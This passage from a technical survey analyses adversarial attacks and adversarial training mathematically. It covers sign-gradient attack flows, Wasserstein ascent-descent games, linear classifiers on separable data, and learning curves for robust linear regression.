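dx/dt ∈ {v : ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1 and v·∇L(x) = ‖∇L(x)‖₁}.

In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2026) identify the sign attack as the forward Euler method for this inclusion. FGSM takes one Euler step of size ε, and the iterated attack takes many smaller ones.

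The ordinary equation dx/dt = sign(∇L(x)) would not be enough. Take

L = 3x₁ − (x₂ − x₁/2)²,

which has a rising ridge along the line x₂ = x₁/2, and start on the ridge at (0, 0). Sign steps increase x₁ every time, but they increase x₂ only every second time, when the input has fallen below the ridge. As the steps shrink, the path approaches the ridge itself, with velocity (1, ½). No sign vector has an entry of ½, but the inclusion allows this velocity because the derivative in x₂ is zero on the ridge.

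### Curves of maximal slope

To prove convergence, Weigand and colleagues describe the flow in a way that needs only distances and slopes. Ordinary gradient ascent, dx/dt = ∇L, already has such a description. Along any path the loss rises at the rate ∇L·dx/dt, which is at most

½‖dx/dt‖² + ½‖∇L‖²,

with equality only if dx/dt = ∇L. A path along which the loss rises at least this fast must therefore follow the gradient flow.

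Now replace the two terms by ‖dx/dt‖^p/p and ‖∇L‖*^q/q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and let p go to infinity. The first term goes to zero if the speed is at most 1 and to infinity otherwise, so it turns into a speed limit. In the second term, q goes to 1. What remains is the definition of a curve of maximal slope for this case:

- The speed never exceeds 1.
- The loss rises at least as fast as the slope at the current point.

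The slope is the greatest increase in loss per unit of distance that a very small move can achieve. Under the maximum norm, it equals ‖∇L‖₁ in the interior of the uncertainty set. At the edge, only moves that stay in the set count. No path within the speed limit can raise the loss faster than the slope, so these curves raise it as quickly as the limit allows. Weigand and colleagues prove that, for a continuously differentiable loss and a convex uncertainty set, these curves are exactly the solutions of the differential inclusion, with the slope at the edge restricted to moves that stay in the set.

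Their simplest example is the descent of x²/2 from x = 1. The curve moves at speed 1, reaches zero at time 1 and stops abruptly, while the ordinary gradient flow, e^(−t), never reaches zero. In the two-point example with θ between 0 and 1, the attacked inputs at time t are 1 − t and 1 + t, and they reach the worst case at time ε for every such θ.

### Convergence of the sign attack

Over a fixed total time T, the attack takes K sign steps of size T/K and clips each coordinate to the budget after every step. Weigand and colleagues prove that, under two main conditions, some subsequence of these attacks converges at every time to a curve of maximal slope as K goes to infinity.

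- The loss must be continuously differentiable in the input, with a Lipschitz gradient. Sigmoid and GeLU activations are smooth enough, as are squared error and cross-entropy with a softmax layer. The common ReLU activation, max(0, z), has a kink and is not.
- The step and the budget must both use the maximum norm. For other norms, the result covers only times up to ε, before a path with speed 1 could leave the uncertainty set.

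PGD attacks usually run past that time. In the CIFAR-10 attack of Mądry and colleagues, T is 14 brightness levels and the budget is 8. Each step is also a quarter of the budget, which is far from the limit of small steps, and the theorem gives no rate at which the error shrinks.

The proof starts from an idealised attack that moves at each step to the point of highest loss within distance α. Its paths satisfy the speed limit, so by compactness a subsequence of them converges as α → 0. A sign step instead maximises the linear approximation of the loss, which introduces an error of order α² per step. Over T/α steps these errors add up to order α, which vanishes in the limit.

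The maximum norm matters because the uncertainty set and the set of possible steps are then both boxes with parallel sides. The attacker can treat each coordinate separately, so clipping after a full step gives the best point in the intersection of the two boxes. Discs lack this property. Consider a disc of radius 1, an input at (1, 0) on its edge, and a gradient of length 1 in the direction (1, 1). A Euclidean step of 0.5 followed by projection raises the linearised loss by 0.16, but another point in the disc, also within 0.5 of the input, would raise it by 0.25. The difference remains in the limit of small steps, where the projected attack starts along the edge at a speed of only 0.71, so it is not a curve of maximal slope.

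### A path that reaches the boundary

Let the clean input be (0, 0), let the budget be 1 in the maximum norm, and take the loss

L = 3x₁ + x₂(2x₁ − 1).

The derivative in x₁ is 3 + 2x₂, which is positive throughout the uncertainty set, so x₁ increases at speed 1 until it reaches the edge. The derivative in x₂ is 2x₁ − 1, which changes sign at x₁ = ½, so x₂ falls at first and then rises.

| Time | Input | Loss | Velocity just afterwards |
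|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 4 | (0, 0) |

At time 1 the first coordinate reaches the edge. Its derivative still points outwards, but the slope excludes moves that leave the set, so it falls from 4 to 1. The path then follows the edge to the corner (1, 1), where the loss is 4, its maximum over the set.

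FGSM takes one step of size 1 in the initial direction and ends at (1, −1), where the loss is only 2. An attack with many small steps that stops at time 1, when their sizes add up to the budget, reaches a loss of about 3. Gaining the last unit of loss requires steps that add up to twice the budget. With steps of 0.25, the attack gains it after nine steps, at time 2.25. This is one step late because the derivative in x₂ is zero at x₁ = ½, so the program leaves x₂ unchanged for one step.

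Here the curve is unique, so the whole sequence of attacks converges. Weigand and colleagues show that uniqueness can fail even for a linear loss. If L = x₁, then (t, 0) and (t, t) are both curves of maximal slope, because x₂ has no effect on the loss.

Non-uniqueness can also change the loss that the attack reaches. If L = x₁ + x₂², the curves from (0, 0) that satisfy the definition include one that stays on the line x₂ = 0 and reaches a loss of 1 at a budget of 1, and another that leaves the line at once and reaches a loss of 2 at the same budget. A program that starts exactly on the line stays there, while a random start almost always leads to the higher loss.

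The flow is also only a local search and can get stuck at a poor local maximum, as the attacker did in the one-point example of the previous section. PGD can therefore converge to the flow without solving the inner problem.

Unlike the SDE model, the result gives the attack a continuous-time limit at a fixed budget, because the number of attack steps grows as the steps shrink. But Weigand and colleagues keep the attacked model fixed and do not analyse a learner that trains against the flow.

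### Attacking a whole distribution

The definition of a curve of maximal slope also applies to paths of data distributions. Weigand and colleagues define the distance between two distributions as the smallest r that allows one to be turned into the other by moving each input at most r and keeping its label. The robust risk is then the highest expected loss over all distributions within distance ε of the data distribution, as in the transport formulation described earlier.

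Up to time ε, a path of distributions is a curve of maximal slope exactly when almost every individual input follows its own differential inclusion. The slope of the expected loss is

E‖∇ₓℓ‖*,

which is the first-order gradient penalty of the section on regularisation. The penalty is therefore the speed at which the expected loss begins to rise when an attacker moves all the inputs at once. Beyond time ε, Weigand and colleagues expect each input to follow the constrained flow around its own starting point, but they have not proved it.

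When the model is fixed and each input has its own budget, the distributional attack is just a collection of individual attacks. Working with distributions matters more when the model's parameters also change.

### A game between two distributions

García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, let the learner choose a distribution ν over parameters. The attacker chooses a joint distribution π of original examples z and altered examples z̃. This joint distribution is a coupling, because it ties every altered example to its original, and its originals must have the same distribution as the data. The payoff that the attacker maximises and the learner minimises is

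U(π, ν) = E[loss of ν on z̃] − c·E‖z − z̃‖²,

with (z, z̃) drawn from π. The attacker pays a price for distance instead of obeying a limit, and a larger c means a weaker attack. In this formula the attacker may also alter the answers, although other cost functions can forbid this.

The distance term is linear in π because the attacker chooses the whole coupling. If the attacker chose only the distribution of altered examples, the distance term would be the minimum over all couplings between the data and that distribution, which is nonlinear in the distribution.

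The distribution ν can have two meanings. If the loss of ν is the average loss of models drawn from it, ν is a random mixture of models. The payoff is then linear in π and linear in ν, even for deep networks whose loss is neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the input. Alternatively, ν may describe the hidden units of one very wide network with a single hidden layer, whose output is

h(x) = E[a·f(b·x)], with (a, b) drawn from ν,

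where f is the activation function. The payoff is still linear in π, and it is convex in ν if the loss is convex in the network's output.

With continuous payoffs on compact sets, linearity or convexity of this kind guarantees a saddle point, so it no longer matters which player commits first. A distribution over altered examples is the kind of randomised attack that produced a saddle point in the one-point example.

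A mixture of models also weakens the guarantee. Suppose there are two classifiers and two possible perturbations, and each perturbation fools a different classifier. Either classifier alone has a worst-case error of 1. An equal mixture has a worst-case error of ½, but only if the attacker must choose a perturbation before learning which classifier will be used. An attacker who knows which classifier was drawn can always cause an error. Standard adversarial training assumes that the attacker knows the parameters, so the mixture solves an easier problem. This objection does not apply to the wide network, where all of ν belongs to one model.

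### Particles and weights

The algorithm represents each distribution by finitely many weighted points, called particles. Every original example zᵢ has N altered copies z̃ᵢⱼ with weights wᵢⱼ, and the learner has M parameter vectors θₖ with weights qₖ. The algorithm must compute how much each player would gain or lose by placing a little more weight on a given particle. For an altered copy, this marginal payoff is its loss minus the penalty for its distance from the original. For a parameter vector in a mixture, it is that model's average loss on the altered data, apart from a term that is the same for all models.

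1. Move every altered copy a step of size η up the gradient of its marginal payoff, and project it back if it has left the allowed domain.
2. Multiply its weight by the exponential of ηκ times its marginal payoff, where κ sets the speed of reweighting. Then rescale the weights so that the copies of each example keep their original total.
3. Move every parameter vector a step down the gradient of its marginal payoff.
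4. Multiply its weight by the exponential of −ηκ times its marginal payoff, and rescale all the learner's weights to sum to 1.

In continuous time, the attacker's weights satisfy

dwᵢⱼ/dt = κwᵢⱼ(uᵢⱼ − ūᵢ),

where uᵢⱼ is the marginal payoff of a copy and ūᵢ is the weighted average over all copies of the same example. The comparison with ūᵢ enforces the coupling. Weight can pass from one copy of an image to another but never to a copy of a different image. Without this restriction, the attacker could put all the weight on the hardest example in the data set.

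On the space of distributions, movement corresponds to the Wasserstein geometry, which transports mass continuously, and reweighting corresponds to the Fisher–Rao geometry, which removes mass in one place and adds it in another. Reweighting can therefore shift an attack out of a poor local maximum without passing through the low-loss region in between, provided a particle already exists at a point with higher loss.

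The one-point example, in which the flow with a single perturbation ended far from the robust solution, shows the benefit. Let the attacker again choose any input from 0.5 to 1.5 at no cost, but place one particle at each end of the range, with equal weights, and start the learner at θ = 0.8, the best fit to the two inputs together. The loss is 0.36 at the input 0.5 and 0.04 at 1.5, so weight moves to the first particle. If w is its weight, the equations are

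dw/dt = 2κw(1 − w)θ(1 − θ),

dθ/dt = w(1 − 0.5θ) + (1 − w)(3 − 4.5θ).

The values settle at w = ¾ and θ = 1, where both losses are 0.25 and the learner has reached the robust solution. The particles stay at the ends because the loss gradient pushes each one outwards.

### The limit of many particles

As the number of particles grows, their weighted distributions approach the solution of two coupled partial differential equations, one for π and one for ν. This is a mean-field limit because each particle's motion depends on the other particles only through the overall distributions. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the Wasserstein distances between the particle distributions and their limits go to zero uniformly over any fixed time interval [0, T].

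The theorem requires bounded domains for examples and parameters. The payoff, the marginal payoffs and their gradients must be bounded and Lipschitz. A wide network satisfies these conditions if its loss is twice differentiable and its activation has a Lipschitz derivative, as the sigmoid and the squared ReLU do but the plain ReLU does not. A further assumption keeps the particles inside their domains, and adding a penalty near the boundary can satisfy it.

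The starting particles must also approximate the attack on each example, not just the joint distribution. This requires drawing the originals first and then many altered copies of each. Drawing independent pairs of original and altered examples is not enough, because each original then has only one altered copy, however many pairs one draws. PGD training, which keeps a single perturbation per example, is far from this limit.

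(Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, also combine particles with a mean-field equation, in their case a McKean–Vlasov process, a random process whose equation depends on the distribution of its own solution.)

### Approximate equilibria

García Trillos and García Trillos measure success by the gap between what the attacker could gain and what the learner could save by changing strategy alone:

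max over π′ of U(π′, ν) − min over ν′ of U(π, ν′).

The gap is zero at a saddle point. If the gap is at most γ, then ν's worst-case payoff is within γ of the lowest possible.

Their proof follows the relative entropy H(ν*|ν), a measure of how far ν is from a comparison distribution ν*. The idea is easiest to see when the particles do not move at all. Under reweighting, convexity in ν gives

dH(ν*|ν)/dt ≤ κ[U(π, ν*) − U(π, ν)],

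and concavity in π gives

dH(π*|π)/dt ≤ κ[U(π, ν) − U(π*, ν)].

Adding the two inequalities cancels U(π, ν). Integrating up to time t and using convexity and concavity once more then yields

U(π*, ν̄) − U(π̄, ν*) ≤ [H(ν*|ν₀) + H(π*|π₀)]/(κt),

where ν̄ and π̄ are averages over the whole run. The sum of the two entropies plays the same part as the squared distance to the saddle point in the previous section. Time averages are necessary because the players may circle around an equilibrium without approaching it, as in f = xy, where the average position over a full circle is exactly the saddle point.

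The bound is useful only if the initial entropies are finite. The theorem therefore assumes that the initial distributions have positive density at every parameter value and, for each example, at every altered version. If the best strategy is concentrated on a single point, we have to compare with a slightly blurred version of it. The gap then shrinks roughly like d·log(t)/(κt), where d is the number of parameters plus the number of coordinates of an example.

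The proof treats the particles' movement only as a source of error. Let η(t) be the movement speed and B a common bound on the payoffs, their gradients and their Lipschitz constants. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most γ after a long enough time if the integral of η over all time is less than γ/(4B²). Since gradients are at most B, no particle can then travel further than γ/(4B), which is 0.0125 when B = 2 and γ = 0.1.

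In effect, the theorem describes reweighting a nearly fixed cloud of candidates, so some of them must be good from the start. Infinitely many particles can meet this condition, but a finite set may need to be very large. Placing a particle within 0.1 of every point in a d-dimensional unit cube, in the maximum norm, takes 5^d particles, or nearly ten million for ten parameters. The particle theorem gives no convergence rate and covers only a fixed time, so the two results together do not determine how many particles a given accuracy requires.

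García Trillos and García Trillos point to a similar algorithm that converges exponentially fast to an exact equilibrium when payoffs are linear in both distributions. The convergence proof assumes that the equilibrium is unique and consists of finitely many points. Their own result needs neither assumption and allows nonlinear payoffs, but convergence is slower and only to an approximate equilibrium.

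### When the attacker is weak

If the coefficient c on the distance penalty is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, and the payoff becomes strongly concave in each altered example. Gradient ascent then finds the best attack from any starting point. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that in this case the attack particles no longer have to cover the whole space. Their setup slows the learner by a factor of K relative to the attacker, and the error from the attacker's lag falls in proportion to 1/K. The learner's initial distribution must still have positive density everywhere.

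The penalty c that the theorem requires can be so large that the attack has little effect. In the two-point example with fixed answers, the payoff is strongly concave when c exceeds θ², so c must exceed 1 to cover every θ from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.2, the best attack then moves the input of (1, 1) by less than 0.17. Moving it by 0.5, the budget in the earlier sections, would take c = 0.36, which the theorem excludes.

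### The test on handwritten digits

García Trillos and García Trillos trained a mixture of two small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with four altered copies of each image and c = 10. Averaging entire networks over time would require storing every intermediate network, so they tried two substitutes. One averaged only the weights qₖ and kept the final networks, and the other kept a limited sample of earlier networks.

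| Training | Clean images | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.41% | 0.68% |
| Mixture with averaged weights | 96.34% | 62.21% |
| Mixture with sampled networks | 93.53% | 58.49% |

The gain in robustness after only four passes through the data is large, but it is hard to compare with the results of PGD training because García Trillos and García Trillos give the step size of their test attack, 0.04, but not its budget. The training attack was probably much smaller than the test attack. If the squared error on an image is at most 2, then with a penalty coefficient of 10, any move longer than 0.45 in Euclidean distance incurs a penalty greater than the error it could add. A single PGD step in the test attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.04 has a length of 1.12.

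To check for an approximate equilibrium, they held one player fixed and trained the other for five more epochs. With averaged weights, the total loss changed by 0.21% when the attacker kept training and by 1.82% when the learner did. Such small changes would be expected near an equilibrium, but also near any point where gradient training has stalled, because the test can detect only improvements that gradient steps find.

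The experiment also does not meet the theorems' assumptions. Two networks cannot cover the space of parameters, and their ReLU activations are not smooth enough. The program multiplies movement and reweighting by the same step size, so movement does not shrink relative to reweighting as the convergence proof requires. The proofs use all the data at every step, while the program uses mini-batches of 64, whose effect García Trillos and García Trillos leave as an open question. With two networks and four copies of each image, the program also has eight combinations of network and altered image per original, while ordinary adversarial training has one.

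## Learning curves that can be solved: linear models

A linear model's worst-case loss has a closed form, so training can follow the exact gradient of the robust risk. For a few losses and kinds of data, the path of the model's parameters is known from initialisation to its limit, so we can check whether training ends at the robust optimum.

### Separable classes

A linear classifier predicts a label, +1 or −1, from the sign of θ·x. If it classifies every training example correctly, its margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, which is the smallest value of yθ·x/‖θ‖ over the training examples (x, y). The data are separable if some classifier has a positive margin, and γ denotes the largest margin that any classifier achieves. The loss on an example is either the exponential loss e^(−yθ·x) or the similar logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yθ·x)).

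On separable data no finite θ minimises the loss, because doubling a θ that classifies everything correctly lowers the loss on every example. Gradient descent therefore lengthens θ without limit, but its direction converges. The gradient is a sum over the examples, each weighted by its own loss, and once θ is long, the examples nearest the boundary have far larger losses than the rest. Later updates therefore add almost entirely multiples of those examples, and a direction built only from the examples nearest its own boundary is the one with the largest margin. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves this convergence and shows that the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. The loss may therefore have to become exponentially small before the direction is accurate.

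A Euclidean attack with budget ε moves every example ε closer to the boundary and changes the loss to e^(−yθ·x + ε‖θ‖). Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that the outcome of training depends on whether ε is above or below the margin γ.

If ε is above γ, no classifier separates the perturbed data. The robust loss then has a finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus some multiple of ‖θ‖. Since the robust loss is convex, its gradient flow converges to that minimiser.

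If ε is below γ, θ diverges as before. The attack moves every example the same distance towards the decision boundary, so the nearest examples stay nearest, and the direction of θ converges to the same largest-margin classifier as without an attack. This classifier also withstands the largest Euclidean attack, so ordinary and adversarial training reach the same robust optimum and differ only in speed.

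With a single example at distance γ and the exponential loss, the flow from θ = 0 has an explicit solution. Its length s obeys

ds/dt = (γ − ε)e^(−(γ − ε)s),

s(t) = ln(1 + (γ − ε)²t)/(γ − ε).

The robust loss is 1/(1 + (γ − ε)²t), and the ordinary loss is the robust loss raised to the power γ/(γ − ε). For γ = 1 and t = 25,000, the formulas give the following values.

| Budget ε | Length of θ | Robust loss | Ordinary loss |
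|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 0.00004 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 0.00016 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.95 | 83 | 0.016 | 9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| 0.9875 | 127 | 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |

A stronger attack keeps the loss, and therefore the gradient, from vanishing, so θ grows longer in the same time. Li and colleagues prove that the part of θ perpendicular to the largest-margin direction stays bounded, provided the nearest examples span the input space. The error in θ's direction is therefore at most a constant divided by its length.

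For any fixed budget, the length grows only logarithmically, so the attack improves the direction by only a constant factor. Li and colleagues obtain a faster rate, about 1/√T after T steps compared with 1/log T for ordinary training, by choosing the budget according to T. This requires the gap γ − ε to shrink like 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. In the single-example flow, the best gap is about 2/√T, which gives a length of 0.80√T (last row of the table).

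This choice requires knowing both γ and the length of the run in advance. It also leaves the robust loss high. In the last row, the robust loss is still 0.20 when training stops, even though the ordinary loss is negligible.

### How many steps a given margin takes

A user may want only a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε, not the one with the largest margin. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) prove that gradient descent on the robust logistic loss, again with ε < γ, finds such a classifier in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε) and in the number of examples. The exponent on 1/(γ − ε) is just above 2.

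The reason is easiest to see in a variant of the Perceptron, a classical algorithm that updates θ only on examples it gets wrong. Suppose every input has length at most 1. The variant draws an example and, if the attacker can make the classifier misclassify it, adds the attacked example, multiplied by its label, to θ. Let θ* be the largest-margin classifier, scaled to length 1.

1. Every update raises θ·θ* by at least γ − ε, because θ* classifies even the attacked example correctly with that much room.
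2. Every update raises ‖θ‖² by at most (1 + ε)², because θ misclassified the attacked example, so the cross term in the square is not positive.
3. After T updates from zero, T(γ − ε) ≤ θ·θ* ≤ ‖θ‖ ≤ √T(1 + ε).

Hence the number of updates T is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))². For γ = 1 and ε = 0.9, the algorithm makes at most 361 updates, and when it stops, every example is at least 0.9 from the boundary. The ordinary Perceptron stops as soon as it separates the data, however small the margin.

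Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer. Charles and colleagues train on the single example x = (1, 0) with label +1, starting the weights at θ = (0, c) and using step size 1. The second weight is useless, but training never changes it because the input's second coordinate is zero. To reach a margin of ε, the first weight must grow to cε/√(1 − ε²), and it grows only like log t, where t is the number of steps.

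The theorem states that this takes at least exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps, but that bound is too high. For c = 1 and ε = 0.9 it gives 22,000 steps, while direct calculation gives nine. The correct count is roughly exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)), which is still exponential. With c = 10, ordinary gradient flow takes a time of about 930 million to reach a margin of 0.9. Under an attack with budget 0.9 it takes only 13, because the attack penalises the length of θ and so shrinks the useless weight directly.

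This speed depends on the gradient steps as well as the adversarial examples. Suppose that in every round the program instead adds the new adversarial examples to the training set and picks any classifier that separates everything collected so far. Charles and colleagues prove that with two training points in d dimensions, the margin can stay below a given target for a number of rounds exponential in d. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far apart, and the program can try them one by one, since the examples that rule out one direction need not rule out the next. Gradient steps avoid this because they change the current classifier gradually instead of replacing it.

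In experiments on artificial data and on measurements of iris flowers, gradient descent on adversarial examples quickly reached a margin equal to the perturbation budget ε, after which the margin grew slowly. This fits the theory, in which the polynomial guarantee holds only up to ε and the margin then approaches its maximum slowly.

### Attacks in the maximum norm

Under maximum-norm attacks, the loss on an example becomes e^(−yθ·x + ε‖θ‖₁), and the attack changes both the speed of convergence and the limiting direction of θ. Li and colleagues show that if the data remain linearly separable when a box of radius ε replaces each example, the direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin on these boxes.

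On the inputs (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, ordinary training converges to the direction (2, 1), which withstands maximum-norm attacks up to 0.417. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 converges to (8, 3), which withstands attacks up to 0.432. With a budget of 0.25, it converges to (1, 0), which withstands attacks up to 0.5, the most that any classifier can. Adversarial training therefore reaches a classifier that withstands attacks within the training budget, but not always the most robust one, because gradient descent still favours a large Euclidean margin and the attack only partly offsets this.

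Li and colleagues' convergence proof requires step sizes that are exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves convergence to the same direction for every constant step size. It also improves the bound on the error after T steps from order 1/√(ln T) to ln ln T/ln T and shows that this rate is the best possible. The two-input example with a budget of 0.25 attains it. In that example, the second weight should be negligible, but it keeps growing like the logarithm of the first. The formula ln ln T/ln T gives an error of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

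The loss may not fall steadily even when the direction converges. For ordinary logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent with a large constant step size eventually lowers the loss at every step, and a step size tuned to the number of steps T can bring the loss down to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice prove that neither result holds for adversarial training. For any budget ε below 2 and any sufficiently large T, they construct a data set on which the robust loss after T steps exceeds a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. If training continues forever, the loss on this data set rises infinitely often.

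Their data set has one example with one large feature and more than T⁴ tiny ones, each smaller than the budget. The robust classifier gives the tiny features zero weight. But the gradient of |θⱼ| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so finite steps push each of these weights back and forth across zero. Each weight adds little to the loss, but there are so many that their combined effect outweighs the progress on the large feature. A gradient flow would hold these weights at zero, so the continuous-time limit removes this effect of finite steps too. The number of features grows with T, however. On any fixed data set that stays separable under the attack, the robust loss still falls at a rate of about 1/T.

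### Early stopping without an attack

In regression, ordinary training can pass close to a robust solution before reaching one that is not robust. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) study this in *Robust Linear Regression*, assuming unlimited training data, inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and outputs generated by a true parameter vector θ₀. The learner trains on unaltered data and is attacked only at test time.

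Let e be the root-mean-square error of the model on clean inputs, so that e² = (θ − θ₀)·Σ(θ − θ₀). The average absolute value of a normal variable is c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 times its standard deviation. The earlier formula for the robust risk under squared error therefore becomes

R = e² + 2cεe‖θ‖* + ε²‖θ‖*².

The flow on clean data, dθ/dt = −Σ(θ − θ₀), has the solution

θ(t) = (I − e^(−tΣ))θ₀.

Along a principal direction with input variance v, the learner has recovered a fraction 1 − e^(−tv) of the true weight by time t, so it learns high-variance directions faster. Ridge regression with penalty strength κ recovers the fraction v/(v + κ), which behaves similarly when κ is about 1/t.

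That similarity matters because, for Euclidean attacks, the best linear model is either a ridge solution or one of its two extremes, θ₀ and zero. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the robust risk at the best stopping time is at most 1.69 times the lowest possible. If all directions have equal variance, it equals the lowest possible. For example, let Σ be the identity, θ₀ have length 1, and ε = 1. The path then runs straight from zero to θ₀ and passes through the robust optimum, θ₀/2, at time 0.69, where the robust risk is 0.90, compared with 1 at either end.

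Whether to stop training early depends on the attack budget. Up to a lower threshold ε₋, the true parameters θ₀ are the robust optimum, so training should run to the end. At or above an upper threshold ε₊, the robust optimum is zero, so training should not start. In this example, ε₋ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and ε₊ = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Between these thresholds, the learner must stop at the right moment. Finding that moment requires measuring the risk under attack, so the procedure still needs attacks even though it avoids adversarial training.

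For other attacks the guarantee fails completely. Suppose again that the features are independent with variance 1 and that the true weights are (0.1, 1). The attacker can now shift the features anywhere within an ellipse whose half-axes are 10 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The robust choice is to drop the first feature, which contributes little and is easy to corrupt. The resulting weights, (0, 1), have a robust risk of 0.036. Gradient flow keeps both weights at the same fraction of their true values, so it cannot drop only the first. The lowest robust risk on its path is 0.91, about 25 times as high. Scetbon and Dohmatob make this ratio arbitrarily large by stretching the ellipse further.

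They prove a similar failure for maximum-norm attacks in high dimensions. Many small weights can add up to a large ℓ₁ norm while contributing little to the prediction. A robust model would drop these and keep the large weights, but early stopping shrinks all weights by the same factor when the features have equal variances.

As a remedy, Scetbon and Dohmatob propose giving each feature its own learning rate. For elliptical attacks, rescaling the features so that the attack becomes Euclidean restores the factor of 1.69. For maximum-norm attacks on uncorrelated features, some choice of rates and stopping time comes within 12% of the optimum. Finding the right rates for a general attack is difficult, so they also give a method that does not use the training path. It estimates θ₀ and Σ from the data, then minimises (e + ε‖θ‖*)², a convex function whose minimiser has a robust risk within 12% of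 the lowest possible, apart from errors in the estimates.

### Many dimensions instead of small steps

The results so far leave out the randomness of training on single examples. Sabelli keeps it and still obtains exact learning curves by letting the number of parameters d grow. The inputs come from a mixture of two normal distributions, one per class. The learner uses streaming gradient descent. At each step, it takes a new example, attacks it with the best Euclidean perturbation and updates θ with step size η/d. One unit of time is d steps.

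The noise persists in this limit. An input with d features has squared length of order d, so one step has squared length of order η²/d, and over d steps these add up to order η². The steps point in nearly independent directions, so their effect on quantities such as the risk or ‖θ‖ becomes predictable, even though θ stays random. Sabelli proves that the robust risk, the distance to the robust optimum and many similar quantities follow the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations. Over any fixed time, they differ from it by at most order d^(−a), for any a below ½, with a probability that approaches 1 faster than any power of d.

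The theorem covers least squares and logistic regression, among other models. It holds only if the covariances of the two classes have the same principal directions, and only while the robust risk stays differentiable. In simulations of these two models, the measured risk concentrated around the predicted curve as d grew.

An SDE gives the same curves. For least squares with a single class and mean zero, it is

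dΘ = −(η/2)∇R(Θ) dt + η√(R(Θ)/d) · Σ^(1/2) dW.

Unlike the small-step limit of Gu and colleagues, this limit keeps η and the budget fixed. The equation therefore describes training at a practical learning rate with a full-strength attack, and remains valid even when the rate is too high for training to converge. However, it requires normally distributed inputs and a model that depends on them only through a weighted sum.

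### Adversarial training as ridge regression with moving settings

For this least-squares problem, let q = ‖θ‖/e, the length of the parameter vector relative to the error. Differentiating the formula for R gives

½∇R = (1 + cεq)[Σ(θ − θ₀) + κθ],

κ = (ε² + cε/q)/(1 + cεq).

The bracket is the gradient of ridge regression with strength κ. So on average, adversarial training is ridge regression whose learning rate, η(1 + cεq), and penalty both change with q. While θ is small compared with the error, the penalty is strong and the learning rate is close to η. As the fit improves, q grows, the penalty weakens and the learning rate rises. The penalty changes because the average absolute error depends on θ, as in the section on regularisation.

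If all directions have variance 1 and θ₀ has length 1, two numbers describe the whole curve: the overlap m = θ·θ₀ and the squared length n = ‖θ‖². The clean error is e² = 1 − 2m + n, and

dm/dt = η(1 + cεq)[1 − (1 + κ)m],

dn/dt = 2η(1 + cεq)[m − (1 + κ)n] + η²R.

The term η²R comes from the randomness of single examples. Without it, training would end at the robust optimum. For general covariances, each principal direction has its own pair of equations, and the pairs interact only through q and R.

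### Why no constant learning rate keeps approaching the optimum

Let θ* be the minimiser of the robust risk and v̄ the average variance of the inputs. The squared distance to θ* changes at the rate

−η(θ − θ*)·∇R + η²v̄R.

The drift towards the optimum gives the first term, and the noise gives the second. The distance shrinks only while η is below (θ − θ*)·∇R/(v̄R). As θ approaches θ*, the gradient goes to zero but the robust risk does not, so this threshold falls to zero. At any constant learning rate, the noise eventually pushes θ away from the optimum faster than the gradient pulls it back.

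In ordinary least squares with noiseless answers, by contrast, the error on every example is zero at θ₀, so the noise vanishes along with the gradient, and any constant learning rate below 2/v̄ brings θ steadily closer to θ₀. An attack prevents this, even when its budget is so small that θ₀ is also the robust optimum, because the attacker still causes an error on every example and these errors vary between examples.

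A learner can avoid the problem by lowering the rate over time. Sabelli analyses two ideal schedules. The Polyak step is half the threshold above and brings θ closer to θ* as fast as possible at each moment, while exact line search lowers the robust risk as fast as possible. The two behave similarly when all directions have about the same variance. When the variances are very unequal, line search can give much smaller steps than the Polyak rule if most of the remaining error lies in low-variance directions. Larger budgets reduce this difference, because a strong penalty κ acts equally in all directions. Both schedules require knowing θ₀ and Σ, so neither is usable as it stands.

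### Where training ends at a constant rate

Sabelli proves that q stays between two positive constants and, assuming that it converges, determines the limit. The average position of θ is then the solution of a ridge regression whose penalty strength is the limiting value of κ. That value solves an equation involving η, ε, Σ and θ₀, so the penalty results from the balance that training reaches between the length of θ and its error, rather than being set directly. Convergence of q is not proved, but in simulations q settled at the predicted value for a range of learning rates, budgets and covariances.

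As η goes to zero, the limit becomes the robust optimum, with the same thresholds ε₋ and ε₊ as in the work on early stopping. Between the thresholds, κ tends to a positive number. Below ε₋ it tends to zero, and above ε₊ it tends to infinity, so θ vanishes.

At a positive rate, training ends elsewhere. The next table solves the two equations above for a budget of 1.1.

| Learning rate η | Final ridge strength κ | Final robust risk |
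|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 2.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.31 |

Even at a rate of 0.1, adversarial training ends with a robust risk slightly above 1, which is the risk of a model that ignores its input. Part of the loss comes from the wrong penalty. When all directions have equal variance, the noise adds equal amounts to ‖θ‖² and e². This pulls q towards 1, and at this budget a larger q means a weaker penalty.

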